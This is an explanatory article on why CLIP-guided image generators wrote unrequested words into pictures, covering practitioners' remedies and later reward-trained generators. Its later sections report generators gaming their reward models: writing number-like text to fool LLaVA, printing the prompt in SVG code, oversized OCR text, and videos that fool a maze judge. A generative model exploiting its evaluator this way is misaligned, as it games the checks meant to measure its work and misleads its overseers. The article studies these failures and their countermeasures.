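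| The same ten datasets with misleading text added | 34.59% | 37.44% | 49.93% | 44.20% |

The projection improved accuracy much more on the photographs its creators had taken (171 in 19 categories, by Azuma and Matsui's count) than on the other two collections. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 12 points, far more than either alternative did.

The projection reduced accuracy most on subjects unlike those in ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 62.02% to 54.38% on ImageNet, but from 58.72% to 40.33% on a dataset of car models. With misleading text on the cars, the projection scored 15.79%, below unmodified CLIP's 21.02%. The projection was learned from ImageNet, so it may have discarded directions that distinguish car models. The same problem could affect image synthesis, where people asked for far more than ImageNet's 1,000 categories, although these tests did not cover generated pictures.

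More recent methods suggest that much of this loss is avoidable. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates writing from appearance without training, by comparing an image's embedding with that of its mirror image. For ordinary pictures, the two embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Adding text lowers it to 0.82, because mirroring changes what CLIP can read but barely changes how it represents objects.

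The method checks whether each of the embedding's 512 numbers changes sign when the image is mirrored. About 7% of the numbers do when the image has no text, and 24% do when it has text. To represent the picture's appearance, the method takes the mirrored image's embedding and adds the original value wherever the sign stayed the same. This raised average accuracy on the three collections of mislabelled objects from 47.42% to 68.69%, compared with 63.61% for the projection. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. The method works poorly on words such as "mom" that look much the same in a mirror, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fully separate text from appearance.

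Their measurements also support the idea that horizontal flips discourage writing in VQGAN+CLIP. CLIP identified the added words in 36.38% of real photographs but in 0.57% after mirroring, so a flipped cutout should give the search almost no reward for normal lettering.

Other researchers changed the image encoder's attention heads instead of its finished embedding. Liu and colleagues raised average accuracy across five OpenCLIP models from 45.6% to 82.4% on the photographs from the 2022 study, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 1 point. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also reports a loss of less than 1%. These results are not directly comparable with those of Materzyńska and colleagues, who used a different model, but they suggest that a model's response to text can be reduced with little loss of accuracy.

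### What separable directions reveal about the encoder

The projections show that a linear calculation on CLIP's final embedding can largely separate information about spelling from information about appearance. Removing the spelling directions changed both the classifications and the generated pictures, so the spelling information affects CLIP's behaviour.

The projections do not show how the image encoder processes written words. It could process letters and objects in separate parts of the network from an early stage, or use the same neurons for both through most of its layers and separate the results only near the end. Either arrangement could produce an embedding with separable directions. Liu and colleagues make a similar point, noting that the 2022 study did not locate the units responsible for reading.

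The final embedding alone cannot show how CLIP processes written words, so the evidence has to come from inside the network. Hufe and colleagues measured a late, sharp rise there in information about added words. They also found that the attention layers add information about both the word and the object to the class token, whereas the layers between them tend to make that information harder to extract. These findings suggest that written words take a partly separate route through the network.

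Written words and scenes could still share some meaning in CLIP's embeddings even if spelling has separable directions. The embedding of a picture of the word "playground" could have a large component for its spelling and a smaller one that it shares with photographs of playgrounds. That would explain why CLIP matched photographs to written category names far better than chance, even though most of its information about spelling can be removed. Repeating the Places365 test with "forget to spell" would help test this. If the matches disappeared, the link between the written word and the scene would depend on the directions that the projection removes.

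## How practitioners kept words out of their images

Most people who made pictures with CLIP in 2021 and 2022 used the options their programs offered, rather than a trained projection, to keep words out: extra prompts, different wording, settings for cutouts and distortions, and starting images. Some also retouched the pictures by hand. Few of the programs' options were meant for removing words, and most of the evidence for them is single pictures, not word counts like those for the "forget to spell" projection.

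### Negative prompts

The most direct remedy was to give the program a second text to avoid. The program already added up the losses for several prompts, so a user only had to give one of them a negative weight. For one of the drawings made with CLIPDraw, the search in effect maximised

score(x, "Hashtag") − 0.3 · score(x, "Words and text")

where x is the drawing. Letters that spell "hashtag" raise the first term, but they also raise the second, which counts against the drawing.

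Frans and colleagues ran this search with and without the negative prompt, starting from the same random arrangement of curves. The drawing made without it contained the word "hashtag" many times, while the one made with it had fewer words and a set of faces like those seen on social media. In two similar tests, penalising "Purple" and "Red" turned a purple and red torii gate (the entrance to a Shinto shrine) mostly green, and penalising "many sailboats" reduced many boats to one.

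The "Hashtag" pair is the clearest published example of a negative prompt reducing written words, but it is a single pair that the researchers chose as an illustration. They report that negative prompts often had a negligible effect. They looked for a negative prompt, such as "a low-quality drawing", that would improve any drawing, but did not find one.

In the public notebooks, users typed a vertical bar between prompts and put each weight after a colon, so a user who wanted peas without text typed "peas | text:-1". The usual weights varied widely. An example in nerdyrodent's *VQGAN-CLIP Overview*, the instructions for a version that runs on a home computer, combines a prompt for a painting of a sunflower with "photo:-1". Clay Mullis, the programmer known as afiaka87, uses "Green grass:-0.1" in *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, the instructions for a packaged version of Crowson's diffusion program,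 and adds that the weights must not sum to zero.

Disco Diffusion has the same rule, because it divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. As a side effect, weights of 1 and −0.3, which add up to 0.7, become about 1.43 and −0.43. Their ratio stays the same, but both prompts pull 43% harder against the diffusion model. Weights of 1 and −0.9 become 10 and −9. Disco Diffusion's limit on the size of each shift partly reduces this effect, but a user who adds a negative prompt may still unintentionally change the overall strength of guidance.

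### How large the weight should be

The toy model of drawing and writing can include a negative prompt. Suppose that letters covering a share f of the image also raise its similarity to the negative prompt by 0.2 · √f, and that the negative prompt has a weight of k. The score becomes

score = A · √(1 − f) + (B − 0.2 · k) · √f

With a weight of 0.3, the gain from writing therefore falls from 0.10 to 0.04. The table shows the best share of letters for each of the three kinds of prompt used earlier.

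| Size of the negative weight | Concrete, such as "peas" | Abstract, such as "focus" | Nonsense string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 39% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | any share scores the same |

At a weight of 0.3, the letters almost disappear from the picture of peas but still fill more than a third of the picture for "focus", because there is little else to draw for that word. A weight of 0.5 removes the letters, but "focus" is just as hard to depict. "Hashtag" probably worked well because CLIP associates the word with social media and the faces on it, not only with its spelling.

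The figure of 0.2 is invented, and a lower one would explain why negative prompts so often failed. If letters raised the similarity to "Words and text" by only 0.05 · √f, a weight of 0.3 would reduce the best share for "peas" from 20% to 15%. A weak response is plausible because captions tend to repeat the words in an image rather than mention that it contains words.

This may be why some people tried other terms. In *Images without 'words'*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, someone complains of misspelled words in pictures from Stable Diffusion, a later text-to-image model. A respondent recommends giving "Graffiti" a negative weight to remove text in Disco Diffusion, or else using Photoshop. The idea makes sense, since photographs captioned "graffiti" usually show large painted letters, but the respondent offers no pictures to support it. The negative weight could also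 push the search away from walls, bright colours and street scenes.

Large weights cause a different problem. PyTTI-Tools' *Scene Syntax*, part of the manual for PyTTI, includes this prompt:

Feathered dinosaurs|birds:1:0.87|scales:-1:-.9|text:-1:-.9

The third number in each group is a stop value. Once the picture matches a positive prompt well enough, or is far enough from a negative one, that prompt no longer influences the search. According to PyTTI-Tools, a negative prompt without a stop will often "go haywire", and the stops in this example prevent "anti-scales" and "anti-text".

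Anti-text is possible because even a picture without letters has some CLIP score for "text". Once the letters are gone, the search can keep lowering that score by adding whatever scores least like text, whether or not it suits the subject.

A little geometry shows how far this can go. If the embeddings u of the picture, v of the prompt and n of the negative prompt all have length 1, then

u · v − k · (u · n) = u · (v − k · n)

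The search therefore behaves as if it had a single new target, v − k · n. The target's angle from the original prompt depends on the weight k and on how similar the two texts are. If their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the angle is about 15 degrees with a weight of 0.3, 67 degrees with a weight of 1, and 106 degrees with a weight of 2. At 106 degrees, the target points partly away from what the user asked for.

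In *Rats!*, Jörn Zaefferer (2022) describes asking Disco Diffusion for a windy coast, with a weight of 5, and then trying to remove what looked like wind turbines. Adding "turbines, towers:-10", which made the ratio 2, had a "very large, unintended effect". The formula suggests that a smaller negative weight would have been safer, although Disco Diffusion's loss is not exactly the one in the formula.

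PyTTI also accepts a picture as a negative prompt. One example in the manual uses an image of an artist's signature with a weight of −1 and a stop of −0.95. This suits prompts for paintings, where a scrawl in the corner is a likely form of lettering. But CLIP's image embeddings lie in their own region of the embedding space, so the embedding of any picture is somewhat similar to that of the signature. The penalty therefore also applies to features unrelated to writing, which is another reason to use a stop.

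### Wording and style phrases

Much of the advice from the period concerned the prompt, and almost all of it was about making pictures look better. In its *VQGAN+CLIP Keyword Modifier Comparison*, for example, NightCafe generated a base image for "Scary skeleton astronaut in space" over 400 rounds, then continued from that image separately with each of 126 style phrases, for another 400 rounds each. Adding the name of a game engine, either Unreal Engine or CryEngine, put a spaceship interior in the background, while "futuristic", "mystical" and "dream" changed little. NightCafe did not report on lettering, although running OCR on the 126 results would have been a simple way to find which phrases encouraged it. *Tagnet*, a user's tool for exploring such phrases, is also about visual style.

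Unlimited Dream Co.'s *Writing good VQGAN+CLIP prompts part one* compares phrases using the same random seed. Adding "Trending on Artstation" to "A stone temple" made the picture look painterly but also added some monks. A phrase chosen for its style can therefore add content. According to the guide's second part, *Writing good VQGAN+CLIP prompts part two*, naming an artist can introduce the faces or writing found in that artist's work, and sometimes the artist's portrait.

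The first of the guide's three remedies is to give the unwanted feature a weight of zero or below, for example "face:0" or "face:-1". A weight of zero should do nothing, since it multiplies the loss for that prompt by zero. Unlimited Dream Co. says negative weights do not always work and shows an example in which the prompt mentioned William Morris, the Victorian textile designer, and the program was turning flowers into Morris's head. With "face:-1", it produced shapes that were half flower and half head, with blank areas where the face would have been. Negative weights could similarly turn lettering into smudged, letter-like marks instead of leaving a clean surface.

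Another suggestion is to write "in the style of" an artist instead of "by". This might reduce the number of portraits, but the guide's comparison, a riverside building in the manner of Georges Seurat, does not address lettering. In Liu and Chilton's example, "happiness in the Dadaism style" still produced the word "DADA".

The guide's preferred remedy is to stop the run before the unwanted features appear, because they get worse as it continues. Stopping early may not harm the picture much, since the annotators in Liu and Chilton's study tended to prefer pictures from early in the run. But it works only if the subject takes shape before the letters do, and the guide includes no evidence about which comes first.

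The toy model suggests replacing an abstract prompt with a description of something the program can draw. "Focus" could become "a photographer adjusting a camera lens". If this raises A from 0.05 to 0.15, the best share of letters falls from 80% to 31%, a larger drop than a negative prompt with a weight of 0.3 produces. Using both lowers it to 7%. But the user then has to decide what focus looks like, which some people had hoped to leave to CLIP.

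### Cutouts and distortions

Notebooks let users change the number and size of the cutouts. PyTTI-Tools' *Settings* describes both as affecting image quality. More cutouts give CLIP more views of the picture but use more memory. Smaller cutouts make the picture more detailed, and larger ones make it more coherent.

Changing the number or size of cutouts is unlikely to prevent writing. Adding cutouts makes the average score less noisy but leaves its expected value unchanged, so a word still raises the score by as much on average. The size of the cutouts may affect the size of the words. If a picture of 400 by 400 pixels has a word 200 pixels wide and 40 tall in the middle, a randomly placed cutout of 300 by 300 pixels always contains the whole word, but one of 224 by 224 does so only 14% of the time. If the word is half as wide, the smaller cutout contains it 70% of the time. Small cutouts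 should therefore favour small words, possibly many of them. Part of a word may also raise the score, which would weaken this effect.

Disco Diffusion can also turn some cutouts grey, which may help it define shapes and edges. Letters stay legible without colour, so this should do little to keep them out of the image.

Distortions are more promising. Changes of perspective had mixed results, but horizontal flips should halve the gain from writing words into the image, to 0.05 in the toy model.

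Flips and a negative prompt might work especially well together. Mirror writing is hard to read but still looks like writing, so it may match "text" as well as normal letters do. If it does, and the negative prompt has a weight of 0.3, letters gain 0.05 from the prompt and lose 0.06 to the negative prompt, so the best picture has no letters. If mirroring also halves the match with "text", letters still gain 0.02 overall, and the best share of letters is about 1% for "peas" and 14% for "focus".

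Nobody appears to have published a test of this combination, and not every program offered it. nerdyrodent's instructions list eleven distortions that users can switch on, including perspective changes, rotation and elastic warping, but no horizontal flip. Flips are also less suitable for pictures in which left and right matter, such as a map or a clock face.

Disco Diffusion users can turn the distortions off altogether. Doing so might reduce writing, but only by letting the search raise the score with pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person, as in the CLIPDraw runs without augmentation.

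### Using several CLIP models

PyTTI and Disco Diffusion can score a picture with several versions of CLIP at once. Crowson and colleagues mention that such ensembles can improve pictures but did not use them in their paper, partly to keep the method within 11 gigabytes of graphics memory. Each additional model takes up a lot of memory, according to PyTTI-Tools.

An ensemble reduces lettering only if some of its members respond less to written words. If one model gives writing a gain of 0.10 and another gives it 0.04, the average is 0.07, and the best share of letters for "peas" drops from 20% to 11%. OpenAI's models, the usual choice, all learned from captioned web images, so combining them may bring little improvement. A model trained on images without text, like the one Lin and colleagues built, would help more, but it would also contribute less when a prompt asks for a sign or a book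 cover.

### Starting images, masks and retouching

People often started from an existing picture instead of noise, usually to control the layout or to transfer a style. This could also reduce lettering, because the picture already shows something other than letters and the run can be short. One example in *VQGAN-CLIP Overview* restyles a starting picture as a Picasso in only 80 rounds. For CLIP-guided diffusion, Mullis recommends skipping 250 to 500 of the 1,000 steps when using a starting image. But written words still improve the image's match to the prompt, so a long run could add them to a picture that began without any.

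Masks limit changes to part of the picture. In VQGAN+CLIP, Crowson and colleagues do this by setting the gradient to zero for the parts of the latent code that should stay the same. Suppose an unwanted word covers 160 by 48 pixels of a 400 by 400 pixel picture, and each cell in the latent grid represents 16 by 16 pixels. If the word lines up with the grid, it occupies 30 of the 625 cells. A user could refill those cells with noise, freeze the other 595 and run the search again. The word might return with the same prompt, so it would help to change the prompt or add a negative one for the second run.

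PyTTI can also apply a prompt only where the picture matches a second text, called a semantic mask. The manual's example is "dragon:3_baby", which turns any babies in the picture into dragons. In the same way, a user could apply the prompt "leaves" only to areas that match "text". This would replace the letters with leaves, whereas a negative prompt does not specify a replacement. It depends on CLIP finding the lettered area correctly, and the manual does not include a test of this use.

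Retouching was the most reliable method. Letters edited out of a half-finished picture can reappear when the user restarts the search, so painting over them after the last run is safer. Retouching takes the user time, which mattered less for a single artwork than for an online service that made thousands of pictures a day.

### Changing the generator

Users could also switch to a generator that made letters harder to draw. PyTTI offers VQGAN and two modes that adjust pixels directly, one of which limits the colours for pixel art. PyTTI-Tools describes these as choices of style. Direct pixel adjustment is unlikely to help, because programs that used it often wrote words into their images.

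Using fewer curves in CLIPDraw might keep words out of the image. Writing "YETI" in capitals takes about ten straight strokes, which is 4% of the curves in a 256-curve drawing but more than half of those in a 16-curve drawing, leaving few to draw anything else. Frans and colleagues did not examine how the number of curves affects lettering, and the user would have to accept a very simple drawing.

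CLIP-guided diffusion should also produce less stray lettering than VQGAN+CLIP, because it favours plausible photographs. Mullis notes that its results lean heavily towards ImageNet and that concrete, photographic captions work best. A user who switches to avoid lettering therefore loses some of the abstract and fantastical subjects that people valued in VQGAN+CLIP.

### Steering towards a theme from inside the network

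Gabriel Goh, a neural network researcher, had developed a more precise way to control whether an optimised image contains text, called faceted feature visualization. He and his colleagues needed it because many of CLIP's neurons respond to several kinds of picture. An image optimised for the Spider-Man neuron, for instance, might show a spider, a costume, the word "spider" or a confusing mixture. Faceted feature visualization was designed to bring out one kind at a time.

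The researchers first collect images of a theme, such as text, logos, faces or nature. They then train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell these images from ordinary ones. The probe uses activations from CLIP's lower layers. Let g(x) be those activations for an image x, let f be the rest of the calculation that leads to the chosen neuron, and let w be the probe's weights. The search maximises

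f(g(x)) + wᵀ ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second, ∇f is the gradient of that activation with respect to the lower-layer activations, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product estimates how much each lower-layer activation contributes to the neuron. The probe's weights then reward contributions typical of the theme and penalise the others.

An invented example with three lower-layer features shows why the second term includes the gradient. The features detect letter shapes, thin legs and the white margins of a page. Letters and legs both activate the spider neuron, with a gradient of 0.6 each, while margins have no effect on it. A probe for text gives the three features weights of 1, −1 and 1. If their activations are a, b and c, the second term is 0.6 · a − 0.6 · b, so the search favours letters over legs and ignores margins. With a simpler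 term, wᵀ g(x), which equals a − b + c, the search would also fill the image with white margins. Goh and colleagues tried the simpler term and found that it gave much worse images.

The same approach could in principle keep words out of CLIP-guided pictures. The CLIP score would replace the neuron's activation, and the program would subtract the second term instead of adding it. This term would target the part of the score that comes from text-like features, whereas the negative prompt "text" penalises whatever CLIP associates with that caption. It would also take more work than typing "text:-1", because it would require a collection of text images, a trained probe and extra computation at every step.

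## What replaced CLIP's gradient, and where the shortcut returned

The remedies that practitioners tried mostly still used the CLIP score to guide the image. From late 2021, developers of text-to-image generators increasingly dropped the score and instead trained diffusion models that take the prompt as an input. They strengthened the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance.

### Guidance without an image encoder

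*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) trains one diffusion model to remove noise both with and without a description of the image. During training, the program sometimes replaces the description with an empty one. Nichol and colleagues did this to 20% of the captions in a second stage of training for GLIDE. The finished model can then estimate the noise in an image x_t in two ways: ε(x_t, c), which takes account of the caption c, and ε(x_t, ∅), which does not. To make a picture, the program combines the two estimates at every step:

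ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅))

The difference in brackets is the effect of the caption, and the guidance scale s multiplies it. Suppose that for one colour value the model estimates noise of 0.20 without the caption and 0.30 with it. A scale of 1 gives the captioned estimate, 0.30, and a scale of 3 gives 0.50.

The formula comes from the same rule as classifier guidance, rearranged:

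∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)

The left side is the gradient of a classifier. The diffusion model provides both terms on the right, so there is no need to train a classifier or use CLIP.

This removes the main incentive to write words into the image. No image encoder scores the picture, so letters earn no reward merely for being legible. *Generative Models* (2026) adds that p(x | c) has to account for the full structure of an image. The model should therefore assign low probability to a picture covered in the word "tyrannosaurus", even when the caption is "tyrannosaurus".

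Some incentive to write the prompt word into the image may remain, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 200 training images contain the word "peas", and half of them have the caption "peas". Another 3,000 show peas without the word, and 30% of those have that caption. The word therefore appears in 10% of the 1,000 images with the caption. In theory, a guidance scale of 3 multiplies the size of each group by the cube of the fraction that has the caption. That gives 200 × 0.5³ = 25 for images with the word and 3,000 × 0.3³ = 81 for the others, so the word would appear in about 24% of the images generated from the prompt "peas". But it would probably appear where it does in the training images, such as on a packet of frozen peas.

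*Generative Models* reports that GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted the technique. It requires training a generator on captioned images, which people had avoided by using CLIP with ready-made generators.

### GLIDE's comparison with CLIP guidance

Nichol and colleagues tested both kinds of guidance on the same generator, which combined a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a second model that enlarged its pictures to 256 by 256 pixels. For CLIP guidance, they used their version of CLIP trained on noisy images, so ordinary CLIP's trouble with such images could not explain a worse result.

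The prompts came from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Evaluators saw two pictures and chose the one that looked more photorealistic or, in a separate test, the one that matched the caption better. If they saw no significant difference, each picture got half a win. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted them into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

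| Guidance | Photorealism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

These scores imply that classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in about 71% of comparisons for photorealism and 62% for the match with the caption. Compared with no guidance, CLIP guidance clearly improved the match with the caption but hardly affected photorealism.

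In automatic measurements, however, Nichol and colleagues found that CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance could, for the same similarity to real photographs. They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples rather than matching the prompt better, and ran the human evaluation to check. The results support their suspicion, because evaluators judged that the method with the higher CLIP scores matched the prompts less well.

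The scores also came from a different CLIP model than the one that guided the pictures. If the suspicion is right, whatever raised the score must have worked on at least two CLIP models. Written words could do that, but so could other features, and the evaluation did not test for lettering.

*FuseDream* (2021) shows how easily the CLIP score can rise without any visible change. The paper describes altering a photograph with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every colour value slightly in the direction that raises the score. The result looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher. In another test, a search meant to turn a dog into a cat raised the score, but the picture still showed a dog.

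### Why another evaluation favoured VQGAN+CLIP

The ratings collected by Crowson and colleagues seem to contradict these results. VQGAN+CLIP scored highest by a wide margin overall and had the highest rating on eleven of the twelve prompts. The raters also preferred GLIDE with CLIP guidance (3.3) to GLIDE with classifier-free guidance (2.3), and they rated the CLIP-guided version at least as high on every prompt.

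The two evaluations differed in several ways:

| | Nichol and colleagues | Crowson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | captions of everyday photographs | twelve of the researchers' own, such as "a charcoal drawing of a cathedral" |
| Version of GLIDE | full size | small public version |
| Task | choose between two pictures | rate each picture from 1 to 5 |
| Main criterion | photorealism and match, separately | match, ahead of quality |
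| Choice of pictures | no selection | best of five for GLIDE and minDALL-E, first result for VQGAN+CLIP |

The generator's size is probably the main reason for the reversal between the two versions of GLIDE. Classifier-free guidance can only exaggerate what the diffusion model has learned about a caption. Scores from a separate comparison by Nichol and colleagues imply that people would prefer the full-size model to a small one about 65% of the time for photorealism and 60% for match to the caption. OpenAI had also removed images of people and some other content from the public version's training data. The public CLIP model was trained on a larger collection, so it could supply some of what the small generator lacked.

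The criterion and the prompts favoured VQGAN+CLIP, whose search directly optimises the match between image and prompt. Crowson and colleagues say photorealism was not their main goal. The selection of pictures put VQGAN+CLIP at a disadvantage, which makes its lead more impressive. But their study compared it with small models on artistic prompts, so it does not contradict the finding that a large generator did better without CLIP's gradient.

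### Lettering with other causes

DALL-E 2 used classifier-free guidance and became known for garbled lettering. OpenAI's paper on the model gives the example of a sign that was supposed to say "deep learning" but came out misspelled. VQGAN+CLIP had the opposite fault, producing recognisable words that nobody had asked for.

The paper suggests two causes. DALL-E 2 draws a picture from a CLIP image embedding, which may not record spelling precisely. The model also receives the caption in chunks of several letters, so it has to learn from images how each chunk looks when written. Materzyńska and colleagues' experiments complicate the first explanation, since CLIP's embedding contained enough information to identify most single words on a plain background. The embedding may contain less information about several words on a sign in a larger scene.

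Developers have since trained generators specifically to render text. The generator Qwen-Image averages 94.9 on LongText-Bench and 89.9 on CVTG-2K, two tests of English lettering, according to *SOTA Visual Text Rendering benchmarks and papers with code* on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe Ideogram 4, the best-rated open model on a public leaderboard that September, as strong in typography.

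A generator that spells requested words well can still produce nonsense elsewhere in an image. Ban and colleagues reproduce the official instructions for rewriting prompts for FLUX.2, a generator from Black Forest Labs. The instructions recommend supplying exact wording in quotation marks for every sign, label or screen in a scene, because the model otherwise fills them with gibberish. This resembles DALL-E 2's fault more than VQGAN+CLIP's, because the scene calls for lettering and the generator has no particular words to put there.

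### How a generator learned to write numbers

Classifier-free guidance removed the scoring model from image generation, but researchers soon used such models again to train generators. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes pictures, a reward model scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. A shortcut learned this way can affect pictures for many prompts, whereas one found during a VQGAN+CLIP run affects only the picture being made.

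Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version called DDPO and applied it to Stable Diffusion. They treat each denoising step as a decision, and score only the finished picture. The basic update follows the average over many pictures of

Σ ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x_0, c)

where the sum runs over all steps. Here r is the reward for the finished picture x_0, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters. The update makes the steps that led to a well-rewarded picture more likely. It needs only the value of the reward, so the reward model can be any program that returns a number.

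Training the generator can also raise ratings more than steering each picture does. For the prompt "wolf", Black and colleagues used a model that predicts how attractive people will find an image. Steering individual pictures with this model's gradient raised the average predicted rating from 5.95 to 6.14 and took almost two minutes per picture. Training with DDPO raised it to 6.63, and the trained generator took four seconds per picture.

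LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described each picture. A second program measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description captured, and this score served as the reward. For prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the pictures became much more faithful to the prompts, but they also began to look like cartoons.

When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals. In the published example, "sixx ttutttas" appears above eight turtles. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack on LLaVA, whose image encoder is a version of CLIP.

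The example fits the explanation for lettering in VQGAN+CLIP. Drawing exactly six turtles is difficult, but a rough caption is enough to influence a model that can recognise text. The generator still drew turtles, so the writing mainly supplied the part of the prompt that was hard to draw. Unlike VQGAN+CLIP, the generator received no gradient showing how to turn a few strokes into letters. It presumably produced letter-like shapes by chance at first, and training then reinforced them. Black and colleagues show one picture of the behaviour and do not say how often it occurred.

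They had no general remedy. For each method, they picked the last saved version of the generator from before its pictures deteriorated. Another option is to penalise the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour, but they cite earlier work suggesting that such penalties may achieve no more than stopping early.

### Captions written in code

The closest parallels to the pictures of 2021 come from language models that draw in SVG, a format that describes an image as code and can include text as well as shapes. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025), a language model wrote SVG code from a prompt, and a program turned the code into an image and scored it. The model learned to raise its score by printing the exact prompt in the image with a text element. The paper calls this the "Text-in-Image Hack" and notes that it works especially well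 when the score comes from CLIP.

SVG makes the shortcut much easier than it was for VQGAN+CLIP, because one line of code produces the whole prompt in a clean typeface.

It also makes the shortcut easier to block. The researchers remove text elements from the code before turning it into an image. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), which reports the same problem with CLIP rewards, instead rejects any code that contains one of three kinds of text element and gives the drawing no reward for its appearance.

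Removing text and banning it give the model different incentives. Suppose a drawing of an owl would score 0.25 without its caption and 0.32 with it. If the program removes the text, the drawing scores 0.25 either way, so the model has no reason to add a caption but also no strong reason to stop. Under the ban, the caption reduces the reward to zero. Neither rule prevents the model from building letters out of ordinary lines and curves, as CLIPDraw did, though this would be harder for the model to discover than using a text element.

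CLIP is still used as a reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains generators with the CLIP score alongside four other rewards, one of which uses OCR to check whether requested words appear in the picture.

### Rewards that favour too much text

Rewarding legible text can make the lettering crowd out the rest of the scene. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied FLUX.1, the predecessor of FLUX.2, with prompts that asked for particular words, such as "speed" on the side of a car. The reward was how accurately OCR software could read those words. Flow-GRPO, an established training method, raised the score to 0.95 but made the text very large and the rest of the picture unnatural. This differs from the appearance of unrequested prompt words, because the user had asked for the text.

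People did not consider the extra OCR accuracy an improvement. Participants chose the best picture from four versions of the generator:

| Version | OCR score | Best match with prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | not listed | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, less training | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, more training | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |

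The remaining choices were ties. On the accuracy of the text itself, participants saw no winner among the trained versions 83% of the time.

GDRO, the researchers' alternative, learns from groups of 16 pictures generated before training begins. It raises the likelihood of the better pictures in a group relative to the worse ones, and another term keeps the best one from becoming less likely. The researchers also propose correcting the OCR score with ratings from a second model, so that a generator cannot score well in an evaluation just by producing oversized text.

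Ban and colleagues found unrequested lettering in images from FLUX.2 after training it with a model of human preferences as the main reward. They had trained the preference model on about five million votes between pairs of pictures. A second reward came from a model that answered yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contained what the prompt asked for, and a penalty discouraged unwanted additions. They examined 205 failures and found two recurring shortcuts. FLUX.2 produced garbled or unrequested text, such as strings of letters on a napkin, or drifted towards photorealism when the prompt had asked for a different style.

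These letters were not shown to spell the prompt, so this case resembles VQGAN+CLIP less than the SVG captions do. The preference model may have associated lettering with pictures that people liked, since many users ask for posters and logos. Ban and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Their countermeasure is a detector that asks a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, whether a picture is free of garbled, meaningless or needlessly repeated text. If the answer is no, the program removes any positive preference reward:

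adjusted reward = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference reward relative to the batch average, and v is 1 if a detector finds a problem and 0 otherwise. If a picture has garbled text, a reward of 1.2 becomes 0, but a reward of −0.5 stays the same. Pictures without garbled text get no bonus, so the generator cannot earn a reward just by satisfying the detector. A second detector uses the same rule for unwanted photorealism.

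The researchers compared several versions with the original FLUX.2 on 1,000 prompts. A language model from Google's Gemini series chose the better picture in each pair. The columns show the trained generator's share of wins with two preference models, the researchers' own and a public one called PickScore:

| Use of the detectors | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
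| Remove positive preference reward | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Add a reward for passing | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the first two generators | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Removing the reward worked much better than adding one, but did not improve the overall result by itself. It did change why the generator won, with clean text accounting for 9% of its wins, up from 3% without the detectors. Averaging the parameters of the two generators combined some of their strengths.

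The text detector looks for garbled or repeated text, so it would probably miss the typical fault of VQGAN+CLIP, such as a picture of peas with the word "peas" neatly written once. A detector for bad lettering therefore becomes less useful against unrequested words as generators get better at spelling. The penalty for unwanted additions might catch the word "peas", but it applies only to prompts that a classifier labels as strict, about 31% of the training set.

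### Shortcuts without lettering

Several other studies from 2026 found generators exploiting their rewards without writing words into the image. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with three rewards separately and with one combination of two. A reward based on human preferences led to garish colours, while rewards for including the right objects led to simpler scenes. All four set-ups produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

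To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one flawed and one sound version. The best of eight existing reward models ranked 68% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They then used about 200 example pictures to refine the instructions for a vision-language model, which reached 80%. Adding the vision-language model's judgement to the preference reward raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but its aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

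*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that long training led a generator to add unrequested people and make its images look increasingly like animation. Penalties for moving away from the original generator delayed both problems. A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), describes research that traces some shortcuts to the random noise added during training, which a reward model can mistake for fine texture. Other work attributes shortcuts to inconsistent human ratings and changes how people label the examples.

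Video generators have the same weakness. In *Wan-R1* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a generator's videos showed a figure solving a maze correctly. The generator learned to show the figure moving smoothly and confidently along a wrong path, and the judge scored these videos highly. Rewards that check the path itself made training stable. Such a check is possible because a maze, unlike most image prompts, has a definite solution.
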